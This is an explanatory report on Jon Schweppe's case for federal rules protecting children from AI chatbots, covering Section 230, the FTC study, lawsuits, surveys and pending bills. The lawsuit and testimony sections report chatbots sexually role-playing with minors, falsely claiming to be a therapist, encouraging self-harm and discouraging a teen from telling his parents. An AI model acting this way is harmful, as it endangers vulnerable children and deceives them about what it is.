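# Jon Schweppe's arguments for protecting children from AI chatbots and companions

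## Who is Jon Schweppe, and how does he connect AI chatbots with social media?

Jon Schweppe is an American conservative policy advocate who works mainly on the regulation of technology companies. He is a senior advisor at American Principles Project (APP), a "pro-family" advocacy group in Virginia, and he spent most of 2025 at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition. In 2026 he called on Congress to pass an artificial intelligence law, covering chatbots among other products, that protects children and gives parents more control. His published writing on chatbots is brief, and his position on them grew out of his work on pornography sites, app stores and the big online platforms, which are his main subjects.

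Schweppe studied economics and finance at Augustana College and worked on political campaigns before joining the American Principles Project (APP) in late 2014. He was its policy director from December 2014 to March 2025, according to the financial disclosure he filed on entering government, reproduced in ProPublica's *Jonathan Schweppe*. His APP profile notes that *The Washingtonian* twice named him among the most influential people in policy for his work on Big Tech. MLex's *US FTC's Ferguson hires two new advisors* (2025) reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson then hired him as a senior policy advisor. The disclosure shows that he took unpaid leave from APP rather than resigning. By February 10, 2026, he had left the FTC and returned to APP, according to Weingarten's *People — ‘Project 2025’ contributor steps away from FTC* (2026). He also writes a newsletter called Populist Solutions.

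An AI companion is a chatbot designed or used mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support. General-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT are nominally different products, but people also use them for emotional support. Nearly a fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 asked a chatbot for mental health advice, a form of emotional support, in 2025, according to *Science & Tech Spotlight*, a briefing from GAO, Congress's audit office.

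Age verification means checking a user's age against evidence such as an identity document. "Age assurance" is a broader term that also includes using software to estimate a person's age and accepting a parent's statement that a child is old enough. Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. Section 230, part of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, protects online services from most liability for what their users post. If one Facebook user libels another, the victim can sue the author but generally not Facebook.

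### From Section 230 to age verification

In June 2020, Schweppe and Craig Parshall, a civil liberties attorney, published *Protecting Free Speech and Defending Kids*, a plan to rewrite Section 230. By then the law had critics in both parties. According to the legal scholars Citron and Franks, conservatives thought it let companies silence opinions, while liberals thought it let them profit from harmful speech. Parshall and Schweppe (2020) argued the conservative complaint at length and also objected that children could reach pornography on platforms that faced no lawsuits for allowing it.

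They proposed making the immunity conditional. A service would lose its protection from civil suits if it facilitated or knowingly permitted an adult's illicit digital contact with a child. It would also lose protection if it knowingly let indecent, obscene or harmful material circulate without a system "designed to effectively screen" out users under 18. The main rules against suppressing opinions applied only to market-dominant companies, but the rules for children applied to any platform that wanted the immunity. Companies that didn't check ages would face lawsuits rather than orders from a regulator, which is why the two men could call this a "small-government approach."

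Schweppe based the plan on a reading of history that he still held in 2025. In his account, Congress offered platforms immunity in 1996 in return for keeping pornography away from minors, but the Supreme Court struck down that duty in *Reno v. ACLU* (1997) and left the immunity standing. He is right about the ruling, but the bargain is contestable because Representatives Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden wrote Section 230 as an alternative to the Senate's indecency rules, and Congress ended up passing both in one act. The proposal does not depend on this history, since Congress can attach new conditions to a benefit whether or not it originally meant to, as long as the conditions are constitutional.

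Schweppe's program thus included age screening from 2020, first as a condition of a legal privilege and, in his later campaigns, as a direct legal duty. The test case was a Texas law that requires commercial websites to verify that visitors are adults if more than a third of their material is sexual and harmful to minors. APP filed a Supreme Court brief supporting Texas, which is summarized in American Principles Project's *APP Files Brief in SCOTUS Case Backing Texas Age-Verification Law* (2024). APP argued that verification had become far more effective and less burdensome since the Court's earlier rulings.

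In a January 2025 Washington Examiner op-ed, *Parents and Texas take on Pornhub at the Supreme Court*, Schweppe defended Texas's age checks for pornography sites by comparing them with checks in physical shops. He argued that the law already makes sellers of pornography, alcohol and tobacco check ages, and that nobody accepts a bar's excuse that keeping children out is the parents' job. He conceded that some minors get around the checks, but said that some also get hold of alcohol and this does not invalidate the drinking age. The Supreme Court upheld the Texas law that June, a decision that Easley (2026), in *Screening Speech*, calls a turning point in how states can regulate sexual content online.

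By then Schweppe was in government. On June 4, 2025, the FTC held a workshop on children and technology companies, and Ferguson told the audience that it "would not have been possible without Jon," according to the transcript, the FTC's *The Attention Economy* (2025). Schweppe moderated the panel on age verification. He suggested to one panelist, Melissa McKay, who had helped draft Utah's law on age checks in app stores, that the underlying issue was parental rights, because app stores let minors accept binding contracts, including terms of service that run to 30,000 words, without a parent's consent. This argument is separate from the one about pornography, since it concerns who may agree to something on a child's behalf and would apply even to an app with no sexual content.

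Both arguments reappeared in his writing after he left the agency. On March 4, in *Congress Should Pass a Federal Age Verification Law This Year*, Schweppe (2026) urged Congress to pass one bill for adult websites and another for app stores. He did not mention chatbots there. Later that month, after the White House published its framework for a national AI law, he wrote in an essay that the framework would keep the support of groups like APP if it included the same two measures and, for AI chatbots, "some level of empowerment for parents and protection for kids."

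That sentence lists pornography sites, app stores and chatbots together. Schweppe names a bill for the websites and another for the app stores, but only an aim for chatbots. He connects the products by applying the same remedy to them, which is that companies should find out which of their users are children and parents should have a say in what those children can use. He doesn't argue in the essay that a chatbot resembles a social network. Whether a remedy designed for websites and apps suits a chatbot depends on how similar the products are.

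### How far the comparison holds

Chatbots and social media can both be more profitable the longer they hold a user's attention. When the FTC questioned chatbot companies in 2025, it asked how they "monetize user engagement," according to Loeb & Loeb's *FTC Issues Orders to Companies Providing AI Chatbots* (2025). Both can also reach a child in private. Ferguson recalled at the workshop that he grew up with one family computer in the living room, where his parents could see and hear what he was doing, while children today have smartphones in their bedrooms.

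Clare Morell of the Ethics and Public Policy Center, an ally of Schweppe's on these issues, writes in *The AI Revolution is Coming for our Kids* that nearly three-quarters of teenagers have used an AI companion and over half use one at least a few times a month, yet only 37 percent of parents know that their child has used one. These figures support the claim that parents often don't know about their children's use, but they don't measure harm, and the first includes teenagers who tried a companion once.

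Chatbots are less like social media in how children get hurt. Maurine Molak told the FTC workshop about her son David, who died by suicide at 16 after classmates threatened him online for months. Many proposed rules for social media address harm like this, which comes from other people. Louisiana legislator Laurie Schlegel, for example, described her bill to stop adults from privately messaging children. Such a rule would do nothing about a companion chatbot, because there is no other person in the conversation.

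The worry with a chatbot is what the software itself writes. *AI Companions & Harms to Children*, by Nguyen, Meyer and Levine, recounts how Reuters revealed in August 2025 that an internal Meta policy allowed the company's chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with minors. Unlike a social network's rules for what users may post, this policy set limits on what Meta's own product could write to a child. That makes the company more directly responsible than a platform that failed to catch a stranger's message, so in this respect the case for regulating chatbots may be stronger than the case for regulating social media.

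The difference also causes trouble for the laws Schweppe helped to promote. New York University researchers point out in *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots* (Tech Policy Press, 2025) that lawmakers wrote age-assurance laws without chatbots in mind, and that chatbots do not fit the platform model behind those laws. The Texas statute, for example, applies when more than a third of a site's material is sexual and harmful to minors. One can try to count the videos on a website, but a chatbot has no fixed stock of material to count because it composes each reply on request. The same product may help one user with algebra and write erotica for the next. A law for chatbots therefore needs another trigger, such as the product's purpose or the likelihood that minors will use it.

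Opponents of age verification also compare chatbots with social media, but they draw the opposite lesson. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, objects that legislators are reusing a social media "playbook" of age checks and bans, which it says cut children off from a technology's benefits without targeting its risks. This objection has some force against a flat ban, but less against the parental controls Schweppe requests, which leave the decision with the family. Parental controls would still require companies to work out which users are children.

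### Section 230 and a chatbot's own words

The immunity that Schweppe wanted to reform in 2020 may not cover chatbots. Section 230 forbids courts to treat a service as the publisher of information "provided by another information content provider," and it defines such a provider as anyone responsible, "in whole or in part," for creating or developing the information. Settled law protects a company for posts its users wrote but not for material it wrote itself. The dispute is over whether a chatbot's reply is more like a user's post or the company's own material.

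The natural reading of Section 230 favors the companies' critics, because no user wrote the chatbot's reply. The company trained the model, tuned its manner and, with many companions, approved the character it plays. During argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* in February 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated content would fall outside the law's protection, but the Court decided the case without interpreting Section 230. Cox and Wyden have both taken the same view of their law. Their view is some evidence of what the law means, but it does not bind a judge.

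A company can argue that its model was trained on text other people wrote and responds to prompts that users supply. That argument is stronger when a chatbot accurately quotes a web page, much as a search engine does, than when a companion composes a love letter to a 14-year-old. Characters that users design and share fall in between, because a user wrote the persona and the company's model generated the dialogue. Courts have generally asked whether a service materially contributed to what made the content unlawful, and under that test the love letter looks like the company's own work.

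If a company lost the immunity, a family would still have to prove its claim, including that the product caused the harm, and the company could still raise the First Amendment. In the 2020 report, Parshall and Schweppe argued that platforms have a weaker free-speech defense than newspapers because they are "just conduits for content provided by others." A chatbot is not a conduit in that sense. This weakens the company's claim to Section 230, but it also removes one of the report's main answers to a First Amendment defense.

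The report's second answer is that the Supreme Court has let the government require even broadcasters to shield minors from indecent material. But in *Reno*, the Court declined to extend its broadcasting cases to the internet, as Schweppe himself complained in the Washington Examiner.

The 2020 plan relied on the threat of losing a privilege. If chatbot companies never had that privilege for what their models write, the threat gives them no new reason to check anyone's age, and Congress would have to require age checks directly. Schweppe does not give this reason for preferring mandates, but it fits the course he has taken.

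### The FTC's inquiry into companion chatbots

On September 11, 2025, while Schweppe was still at the agency, the FTC opened a study of companion chatbots. It used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets the commission demand information from companies without accusing them of breaking the law. The orders went to Alphabet, Meta, Instagram, OpenAI, Snap, xAI and Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *FTC questions OpenAI, Meta and others over child protections in AI companions* (2025). Several of the seven also run social networks or video platforms, so the two industries share some owners.

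The FTC asked what the companies had done to evaluate the safety of their chatbots as companions, to limit use by and harm to children and teenagers, and to warn users and parents of the risks. Its orders also asked how the companies develop and approve characters, process what users type, and test for harm before and after release. Ferguson presented the study as a way to protect children while keeping the United States ahead in AI. Schweppe later praised the White House framework for combining the same two aims.

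A study of this kind can lead to a public report, to enforcement or to no visible result. Lennett noted at the time, in *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children*, that the commission had given no timetable, and the law firm DLA Piper (2025) warned that such work often takes years. The FTC appears not to have published any findings by early December 2026. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*, from September 2026, describes a separate investigation.

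Schweppe worked at the agency from March 2025 to early 2026, a period that includes the launch, but this is not evidence that he was involved in it. Commissioner Melissa Holyoak made the public proposal at the June workshop, where she called for a 6(b) study of companion chatbots and cited reports that some had encouraged self-harm and role-played sexual relationships with young users. Schweppe, who was introducing the speakers, thanked her for "very thoughtful remarks for us to consider."

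Schweppe has not claimed credit for the chatbot inquiry since. In *Fund the FTC*, a Populist Solutions post from spring 2026, he looks back on his year at the agency and reprints a letter in which APP and its allies ask Congress to raise the FTC's budget. They praise Ferguson's record on children, citing a $10 million settlement with Disney over children's data and the agency's guidance supporting age verification, but do not mention the chatbot study.

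## What harms does he point to, and what do the lawsuits and research show?

Schweppe's most direct statement about harm is a short endorsement of the CHATBOT Act, a bill Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz introduced in April 2026 that would give parents controls over their children's chatbot use. "We've read the horrific chatbot stories in the news," Schweppe wrote in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Statements of Support for CHATBOT Act*, adding that APP had also heard from victims and their families. He did not name any victim, company or product.

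Schweppe is no more specific elsewhere. His March essay mentions self-harm and sexual exploitation only in a passage he quotes from the White House framework. In June he told Politico that he and other advocates had asked White House officials to add the GUARD Act, or some other rule on children's use of chatbots, to a package of bills. "We really made the case," he said in *White House's new push to block state AI laws* (2026), but his quoted remarks describe no particular harm.

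Other supporters of the CHATBOT Act were more explicit than Schweppe about the harms. Penny Nance of Concerned Women for America wrote of sexual content, "false gender ideology" and encouragement to suicide, and Donna Rice Hughes of Enough Is Enough cited sexual conversations with Meta's companions. The best-known news stories by that spring came from lawsuits against Character Technologies and OpenAI. These cases are the public background to a statement like Schweppe's, though he has not said which of them he had in mind.

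### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a Florida boy, began using Character.AI shortly after he turned 14 in April 2023, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. The app lets users talk with invented characters, and the case centers on one from *Game of Thrones*. He died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, told a Senate subcommittee that the chatbot had engaged in sexual role-play with him, presented itself as his romantic partner and falsely claimed to be a licensed psychotherapist (*Testimony of Megan Garcia*, 2025). When he confided suicidal thoughts, she said, it never told him that it wasn't human and that he should talk to someone who could help. In their last exchange, it encouraged him to "come home" to it.

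Because the messages survive, what the chatbot wrote is harder to dispute than its effect on Setzer. But "Come home" could be an invitation to die or the next line of a love story, and a program continuing a romantic scene may produce it without any sign of having detected his meaning. Kevin Roose reported in The New York Times in October 2024 that when Setzer had earlier written plainly about suicide, the character told him not to talk like that. A defense lawyer could present that reply as discouragement. Garcia's lawyers could answer that the software stayed in character with a child in crisis when it should have dropped the fiction.

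In October 2024, Garcia sued the company, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, which she accused of helping to develop the technology. Her claims included strict product liability, negligence, wrongful death and deceptive trade practices, according to The Dispatch. Unlike negligence, strict liability doesn't require proof that the manufacturer was careless, only that its product was defective and caused harm. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the First Amendment protects what chatbots write.

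Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go forward on May 21, 2025. At that stage, a judge decides only whether the plaintiff could win if all of the plaintiff's allegations were true, so the ruling is not a finding that Character.AI harmed anyone.

The order's main contribution was to treat the app partly as a product. Conway allowed product liability claims that arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app," as Law360 quotes the order. The lack of an age check is easy to classify as a defect in the app. A character's declaration of love looks more like expression, but Garcia could argue that the defect was a design that let the software send it to a 14-year-old. The parties never had to litigate the exact boundary between defects and expression.

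Conway also left the free-speech question open. Garcia told the senators that the court had "so far rejected" the company's First Amendment arguments, which slightly overstates the ruling. Conway wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output is speech "at this stage," the Free Speech Center reported, and she found that the company could assert its users' right to receive that output. These positions are hard to reconcile, because a right to receive speech seems to require that the output be speech. A post on Eric Goldman's blog, *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, called this part of the opinion weird.

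Character Technologies had argued that the First Amendment bars such a suit, as it has barred similar claims against other media for decades, and asked for permission to appeal at once. The free-speech group FIRE supported the request in a brief arguing that AI output deserves the same protection as expression made with any other tool, according to the group's case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* Both arguments fit a novel or film, whose author meant to say something, better than they fit a chatbot's reply that no person wrote or read before a child received it. But FIRE was right that the question mattered well beyond this family, and the case ended before a higher court answered it.

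A court filing on January 7, 2026 showed that Garcia had agreed to settle with all the defendants, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The court then dismissed the suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the agreement or reopen the case, JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports. The companies also agreed to settle suits by families in Colorado, New York and Texas, and the filings did not disclose the terms, according to the Jamaica Gleaner (2026). Defendants settle for many reasons, including the cost and publicity of a trial, and no jury decided whether the chatbot contributed to Setzer's death.

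### The Texas family, the Raines and the states

Garcia spoke at a Senate hearing on September 16, 2025, which was Congress's first major hearing on chatbot safety, according to Lima-Strong (2025). Two other parents testified, including a Texas mother who identified herself only by her initials, A.F. (2025). Her son, a teenager with autism, downloaded Character.AI in 2023, when Apple's store rated it suitable from age 12. Within months, she said, he had daily panic attacks, lost 20 pounds and harmed himself. She found conversations on his phone in which, by her account, chatbots had sexually exploited him, encouraged self-harm and told him that killing his parents would be an understandable response to limits on his screen time. In a more cautious headline about the suit, NPR wrote that a chatbot had "hinted" at this. Her son was living in a residential treatment center at the time of the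 hearing.

She and the family of an 11-year-old filed the complaint in December 2024, asking the court to take Character.AI offline until the company fixed the alleged defects. Teenagers can develop panic attacks and paranoia for many reasons, so his decline after downloading the app doesn't prove that the app caused it. The messages are stronger evidence of how the product behaves than of what caused his illness.

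Schweppe has not cited A.F.'s case, but two details of her testimony bear on his program. She said the company forced the family into arbitration by invoking a contract her son supposedly accepted at 15, which capped its liability at $100. Schweppe made a similar complaint about minors and binding contracts at the FTC workshop. She also said the family already used screen time limits and parental controls, and kept their son off social media. Those controls evidently didn't alert them to what a chatbot was writing, so the case supports parental tools only if they work within the chatbot itself.

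Matthew Raine testified about his son Adam, who died by suicide at 16 after long conversations with ChatGPT. He said the chatbot had discouraged Adam from seeking help from his parents, according to The Public's Radio. ChatGPT is a general-purpose assistant, so the alleged harms extend beyond products sold as companions. The Raines sued OpenAI in August 2025. OpenAI denied responsibility and said in court that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. If both accounts are accurate, ChatGPT repeatedly gave the standard advice to seek help but continued the conversation, and a jury would have to decide whether that was enough.

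States have also sued. Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character Technologies in January 2026, a day after the Garcia settlement became public, and accused it of preying on children and leading them into self-harm. Florida has sued OpenAI. These complaints are allegations, as the families' are. Under consumer protection laws, an attorney general can usually seek penalties and court orders over misleading safety claims without proving that the product caused a particular child's death, which is the hardest part of a family's case. A state also has less reason than a grieving family to accept a confidential settlement.

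### What the research measures

Robbie Torney (2025) of Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families, told the same hearing that children were using chatbots "at massive scale" and that real harm was "already documented." The evidence of widespread use is much better than the evidence on how common the harm is.

Common Sense Media's survey *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025) produced the widely repeated figure that nearly three-quarters of teenagers have tried an AI companion. It covered a nationally representative sample of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2025. About a third of those who had used a companion said they had discussed something important with it instead of with a person. A similar share had felt uncomfortable with something it said or did.

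Campaigners have repeated the main figure imprecisely. ParentsTogether Action's *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025) says 72 percent of teenagers have had an experience with "an AI chatbot," a much broader category than companions. Nance's statement for the CHATBOT Act says "over 70%" of kids are "now using this technology," but the figure includes teenagers who had tried a companion only once, and the survey covered nobody under 13.

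The Pew Research Center's survey of 1,458 teenagers in the autumn of 2025 had rather different results. In it, 64 percent said they used chatbots of any kind, 12 percent had used one for emotional support or advice, and 9 percent used Character.AI. Companions are a type of chatbot, so it would be strange if more teenagers had used companions than had used chatbots. Most likely, the respondents understood the two surveys' questions differently. The smaller numbers, such as Pew's 12 percent, are probably a better guide to how many children have something like a relationship with a chatbot, though even those are rough.

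Adult researchers for ParentsTogether Action opened Character.AI accounts registered to children, talked with 50 characters for a total of 50 hours and counted 669 harmful interactions, or about one every five minutes. They classed 296 of these as grooming or sexual exploitation. The test is good evidence that the company's safeguards failed on children's accounts in 2025, but poor evidence of what an ordinary child encountered, because the testers worked for a campaign group, chose the characters and steered the conversations.

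To learn whether chatbots make people worse off, researchers need to compare similar people who use them differently. A team from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI came closest in 2025, when they randomly assigned 981 adults to text or voice chatbots and to different kinds of conversation for four weeks. People who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it at the end. But the researchers did not assign the amount of use, so loneliness may have led people to use the chatbot more. The study also included no minors and no group that went without a chatbot.

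Individual tragedies do not reveal the missing rate either. More than 20 million Americans are aged 13 to 17, and about one in five high school students told the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2023 that they had seriously considered suicide in the past year. If half of all teenagers used companions, and use had no connection with distress, about two million would be both users and at risk. Some of them would die with chatbot conversations on their phones even if the software had no effect on anyone. Known cases can also understate the harm, because most parents don't know that their child has used a companion, and a harm that nobody connects with a chatbot never becomes a lawsuit or a news story.

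A product can be defective even if it rarely hurts anyone. In design defect cases, courts commonly ask whether a feasible alternative design would have reduced the danger at a reasonable cost. If a chatbot with ten million young users caused the death of one in a million of them each year, ten children would die annually, and no survey of a thousand teenagers would detect it. If the company could prevent most of those deaths by having the software break character and refer users to a crisis line, few people would think it reasonable not to. The Texas complaint similarly alleges that safer designs are "manifestly feasible" at negligible cost.

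How often a product harms children matters more when a rule would keep all minors away from it, because the rule also takes it from the children it doesn't hurt. Schweppe's "horrific" stories therefore support the safeguards and parental controls in the CHATBOT Act better than they support a ban.

### Evidence of benefit

Some teenagers do report benefits from companions. In the Common Sense Media survey, 39 percent of users said they had practiced social skills with a companion, such as starting a conversation, and then used them in real life. Eighty percent of users spent more time with their friends than with companions. Ryan McBain of RAND and colleagues surveyed 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21 in 2025. More than nine in ten of those who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice considered the advice helpful.

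These are users' own judgments, and users would rate a chatbot that flatters and agrees with them as helpful whether or not its advice was any good. Mitch Prinstein (2025) of the American Psychological Association urged senators to judge AI by human well-being and safety rather than by innovation alone. By that standard, the benefits are about as poorly measured as the harms. ITIF argues that a feature that harms one child may benefit another, so parents should be able to adjust chatbots to the child. This is close to Schweppe's position on parental control, although ITIF opposes much of what he wants on age checks.

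### What the companies changed

Hours before the September 2025 hearing, OpenAI promised to try to detect users under 18 and to let parents set hours when a teenager can't use ChatGPT. Josh Golin of the children's advocacy group Fairplay told Fortune (2025) that making a splashy announcement on the eve of a damaging hearing was "a fairly common tactic." The timing suggests that pressure worked, which is a reason to hold hearings and bring lawsuits whatever the company's motives.

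In August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a separate version for ages 13 to 17. It has stronger protections around suicide, self-harm and romantic or sexual chats, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Faces Safety Scrutiny After Introducing 'ChatGPT For Teens'* (2026). In *There's only one way to make AI safe for kids*, the columnist Abby McCloskey (2026) objected that such features treat damaging content as the main problem. She worries most about how AI use affects teenagers' critical thinking and social development, which neither a filter nor a rule written around the cases in the lawsuits would address.

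Character.AI went furthest, announcing in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by November 25. Until then it would limit them to two hours a day, and it would offer them other features such as interactive stories. The change shows that a company built around companions could withdraw the riskiest feature from minors without a federal law ordering it to. It was not an admission of fault, and federal evidence rules generally bar plaintiffs from using a later safety improvement to prove that the earlier product was defective. The company said it would identify minors by combining its own age-estimation model with outside tools, but minors whom the software mistakes for adults can still use open-ended chat.

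## Which federal rules does he support, and what would they do?

A company that restricts its own chatbot can lift the restriction later, and its competitors don't have to follow. Schweppe wants Congress to set rules for all chatbot companies. He has publicly backed three bills: the SCREEN Act for pornography websites, the App Store Accountability Act for app stores and the CHATBOT Act for chatbots. Congress does not appear to have passed any by early December 2026. Unpassed bills expire when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

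### Pornography sites and app stores

The SCREEN Act would apply Texas's age-check rule for pornography sites nationwide, with the same one-third threshold. Parents have no role in the age check. The House version requires "a system or process" that determines whether a user is more likely than not a minor, which leaves much of the detail to the FTC, according to Bernard (2026), in *Bipartisan Smorgasbord of Children’s Online Safety Legislation Passes the House*. The FTC would enforce the law, and state attorneys general could also sue.

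The House passed that version 267–117 on June 29, 2026, as part of the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act. The Senate has its own SCREEN Act, which won a 15–13 party-line vote in the Commerce Committee on August 5. Too few senators attended in person for the result to count, so the committee has to vote again, according to its *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*.

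The App Store Accountability Act would cover the companies that run app stores, chiefly Apple and Google. A store would verify users' ages, get a parent's consent before a minor could download an app, and tell the app's developer the user's age group. The parent would control the download but not what happens inside the app. The FTC and state attorneys general would again enforce the law.

Senator Mike Lee's version of the App Store Accountability Act went to the Commerce Committee in May 2025 and had not moved by August 2026, according to My Democracy (*Should App Stores Verify Users' Ages and Get Parental Consent for Minors?*). The House left the measure out of its package. According to Bernard, Politico reported in June that the White House and Senator Marsha Blackburn planned to put it in a Senate package. In September, an Alabama sheriff was still asking for a vote (Burch, 2026, *Congress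 should pass the App Store Accountability Act*).

Texas, Utah, Louisiana and Alabama already have similar laws. Alabama's takes effect on January 1, 2027. *Apple and Google’s trade group sued Marshall over Meta-backed app store law* (Everett, 2026) reports that Meta, X and Snap supported the bill, while Apple and Google fought it. In October the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group to which Apple and Google belong, sued to block it. Meta has an obvious interest in the law, which makes someone else responsible for checking ages. But the law would also make things easier for families, who would prove a child's age once instead of to every app.

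Schweppe's evidence that the public wants both bills is a survey by Cygnal, a Republican polling firm. In his March essay, he reports that 81 percent of voters support the SCREEN Act and 83 percent support the App Store Accountability Act. He doesn't give the question wording, sample size or dates. The wording matters a lot because nearly everyone will agree that pornography sites should keep children out, but fewer might agree if the question mentioned that adults would have to show a driver's license or scan their faces. Neither figure measures support for rules on chatbots. He also calls age verification one of the most bipartisan policies a pollster can test. That may be true of voters, and the House package drew votes from both parties, but the Democrats on the Senate committee voted against the SCREEN Act.

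### The CHATBOT Act

The CHATBOT Act is the only one of the three bills written for chatbots. Schweppe endorsed it in April, and the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor* lists APP among the bill's supporters.

The U.S. Senate's *CHATBOT Act* (2026), as introduced on April 28, covers websites, online services and apps whose "primary function" is to provide a chatbot capable of open-ended conversation. It exempts customer service bots, other narrow tools and educational products. The definition covers both companions and general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT. It may not cover a chatbot inside a social network, because a court could easily find that providing a chatbot is not Instagram's primary function. That would be an awkward gap, since Meta's policy on "romantic or sensual" conversations caused one of the best-known chatbot scandals.

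A child under 13 could use a covered chatbot only through a family account, which a parent controls. Before a teenager aged 13 to 17 could open an account, the company would have to notify a parent and get the parent's verifiable consent. The parent could set up a family account or let the teenager use an ordinary one. On an ordinary account, the company would have to lock certain settings at the most protective level. Companies would also have to close minors' existing accounts if a parent had not approved them.

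Through a family account, a parent could limit how long the child uses the chatbot and turn off rewards, notifications, purchases and unprompted messages. The parent could also decide how long the chatbot remembers what the child tells it, read a full record of the conversations and get an alert if the child tried to get around the controls. The bill would also ban using minors' personal data for targeted advertising. The FTC would enforce these rules, and state attorneys general could sue over the ones on accounts and consent. Companies would have a year to prepare after the bill became law.

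"Most protective" is clear enough for notifications, which would be off. For limits on a teenager's time, it could literally mean zero minutes, and the FTC or a court would have to find a more sensible reading.

A bigger problem is that these duties begin only when the company knows a user is a minor. Knowledge can be "fairly implied on the basis of objective circumstances," so a company could not safely ignore a user who keeps mentioning ninth grade. But the bill explicitly does not require companies to verify ages or collect any age data they don't already collect. A company that makes little effort to learn its users' ages could therefore have fewer duties than one that runs age-estimation software.

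The chatbot bill Schweppe endorsed in April requires neither age verification nor parental attestation, which is odd given his emphasis on verifying age. In March, he had described the White House framework's call for age assurance as "in other words, a federal age verification law," although the framework's own example was parental attestation, which needs no document.

The Commerce Committee approved an amended version by voice vote on August 5 and sent it to the full Senate. The amendments regulate what chatbots write as well as what parents can control. Companies would have to make reasonable efforts to stop chatbots from giving minors obscene material or materially assisting a suicide. They would also have to refer suicidal minors to crisis services and, if there is a family account, tell the parents. These duties address the allegations in the Garcia and Raine cases more directly than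 the parental controls, because most of them would apply even if no parent was watching.

### Proposals to keep minors off companions

Senator Josh Hawley's GUARD Act would take the decision about AI companions away from parents by requiring companies to verify every user's age and shut out anyone under 18. According to the bill text on Bill Sponsor, companies could not rely on asking for a birth date or assume that a user is an adult because she shares an internet connection with one. According to Roll Call, it would also be a crime for companies to knowingly offer a chatbot that has sexually explicit exchanges with minors or pressures them into suicide. K-12 Dive puts the penalties at up to $100,000 per offense.

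The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill 22–0 on April 30, with an amendment that limited the age checks to companions, Roll Call reported. wtfvote.us' *GUARD Act* lists the bill as reaching the Senate's calendar in May. It does not appear to have received a floor vote since. Blackburn's draft of a national AI law, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, would also ban companies from providing companions to minors, she writes in her 2026 op-ed, *America Needs One Rulebook for Artificial Intelligence*.

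Schweppe has not plainly endorsed either ban. He came closest in June with a request to the White House, but either the GUARD Act or some other rule on children's use of chatbots would have satisfied it. In his March essay, he praised Blackburn for working to get her own provisions into the final bill and wrote that "that's what we should all be doing," but he did not mention her companion ban. Blackburn's April list of supporters omits APP, though she didn't present it as complete. Schweppe's support for the CHATBOT Act is weak evidence either way, because someone could consistently want a ban on companions and parental controls for every other chatbot.

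### A 15-year-old looks for a companion

Suppose a 15-year-old wants a romantic AI companion without her parents finding out. She tries an app, then the same service in a browser, then a general-purpose chatbot. The table shows what each bill would do if it were law. For the CHATBOT Act, it uses the account rules in the bill as introduced.

| | Companion app | Same companion in a browser | General-purpose chatbot |
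|---|---|---|---|
| App Store Accountability Act | Parent must approve the download | No effect | Parent must approve the app, but not the website |
| CHATBOT Act | Parent must approve the account, if the company knows she is a minor | Same rule, but the company is less likely to know | Same rule |
| SCREEN Act | Little or no effect | Blocks her only if over a third of the site's material is harmful to minors | Little or no effect |
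| GUARD Act | Blocks her | Blocks her | No age check |

The bills Schweppe supports would work best when a child uses a companion through an app, and they would work better together. The app store would ask a parent before the download and tell the developer that the user is a minor. The developer would then know the child's age group even if the child entered a false birth date, so the CHATBOT Act's duties would apply. If the parents approved both the download and the account, the child could use the companion with the protective settings on.

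If she uses the chatbot in a browser, she doesn't go through an app store. The CHATBOT Act would let the company treat her as an adult if she claims to be 25 and nothing else reveals her age. The bill's consent rule for teenagers also takes effect only when they create an account, so it wouldn't cover a site that lets visitors chat without one. Only the GUARD Act would clearly require the site to check her age.

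A girl's parents might well approve a general-purpose chatbot because she needs it for homework, and she could then ask it to play her boyfriend. The CHATBOT Act would let her parents limit her time and, with a family account, read the conversation, but it would not forbid an affectionate exchange that did not involve obscenity or suicide. The GUARD Act's age checks would apply only if the chatbot counted as a companion. Adam Raine used ChatGPT, so a ban limited to companions might not have protected him, although the GUARD Act's criminal provisions could still apply to some of what a general-purpose chatbot writes.

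### Privacy and anonymity

A service has to check adults too in order to find the children among its users. ITIF objects that identity checks make people reveal who they are and exclude adults who have no government ID. Schweppe's comparison with a shop is weakest here, because a clerk glances at a license and hands it back, while a website can keep a copy and connect it to everything the customer does next. With an AI companion, that could include things the user has never told another person.

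Supporters can reply that an age check need not reveal a user's name. ITIF itself regards estimating age from a face scan as more private than checking an ID, and it cites a 99.3 percent success rate for 13- to 17-year-olds from the software company Yoti. But Yoti has counted a teenager as correctly identified if the software estimated her age as under 25, not under 18. A service that used that cutoff would catch nearly all minors but would also ask many adults in their early twenties for more proof of age.

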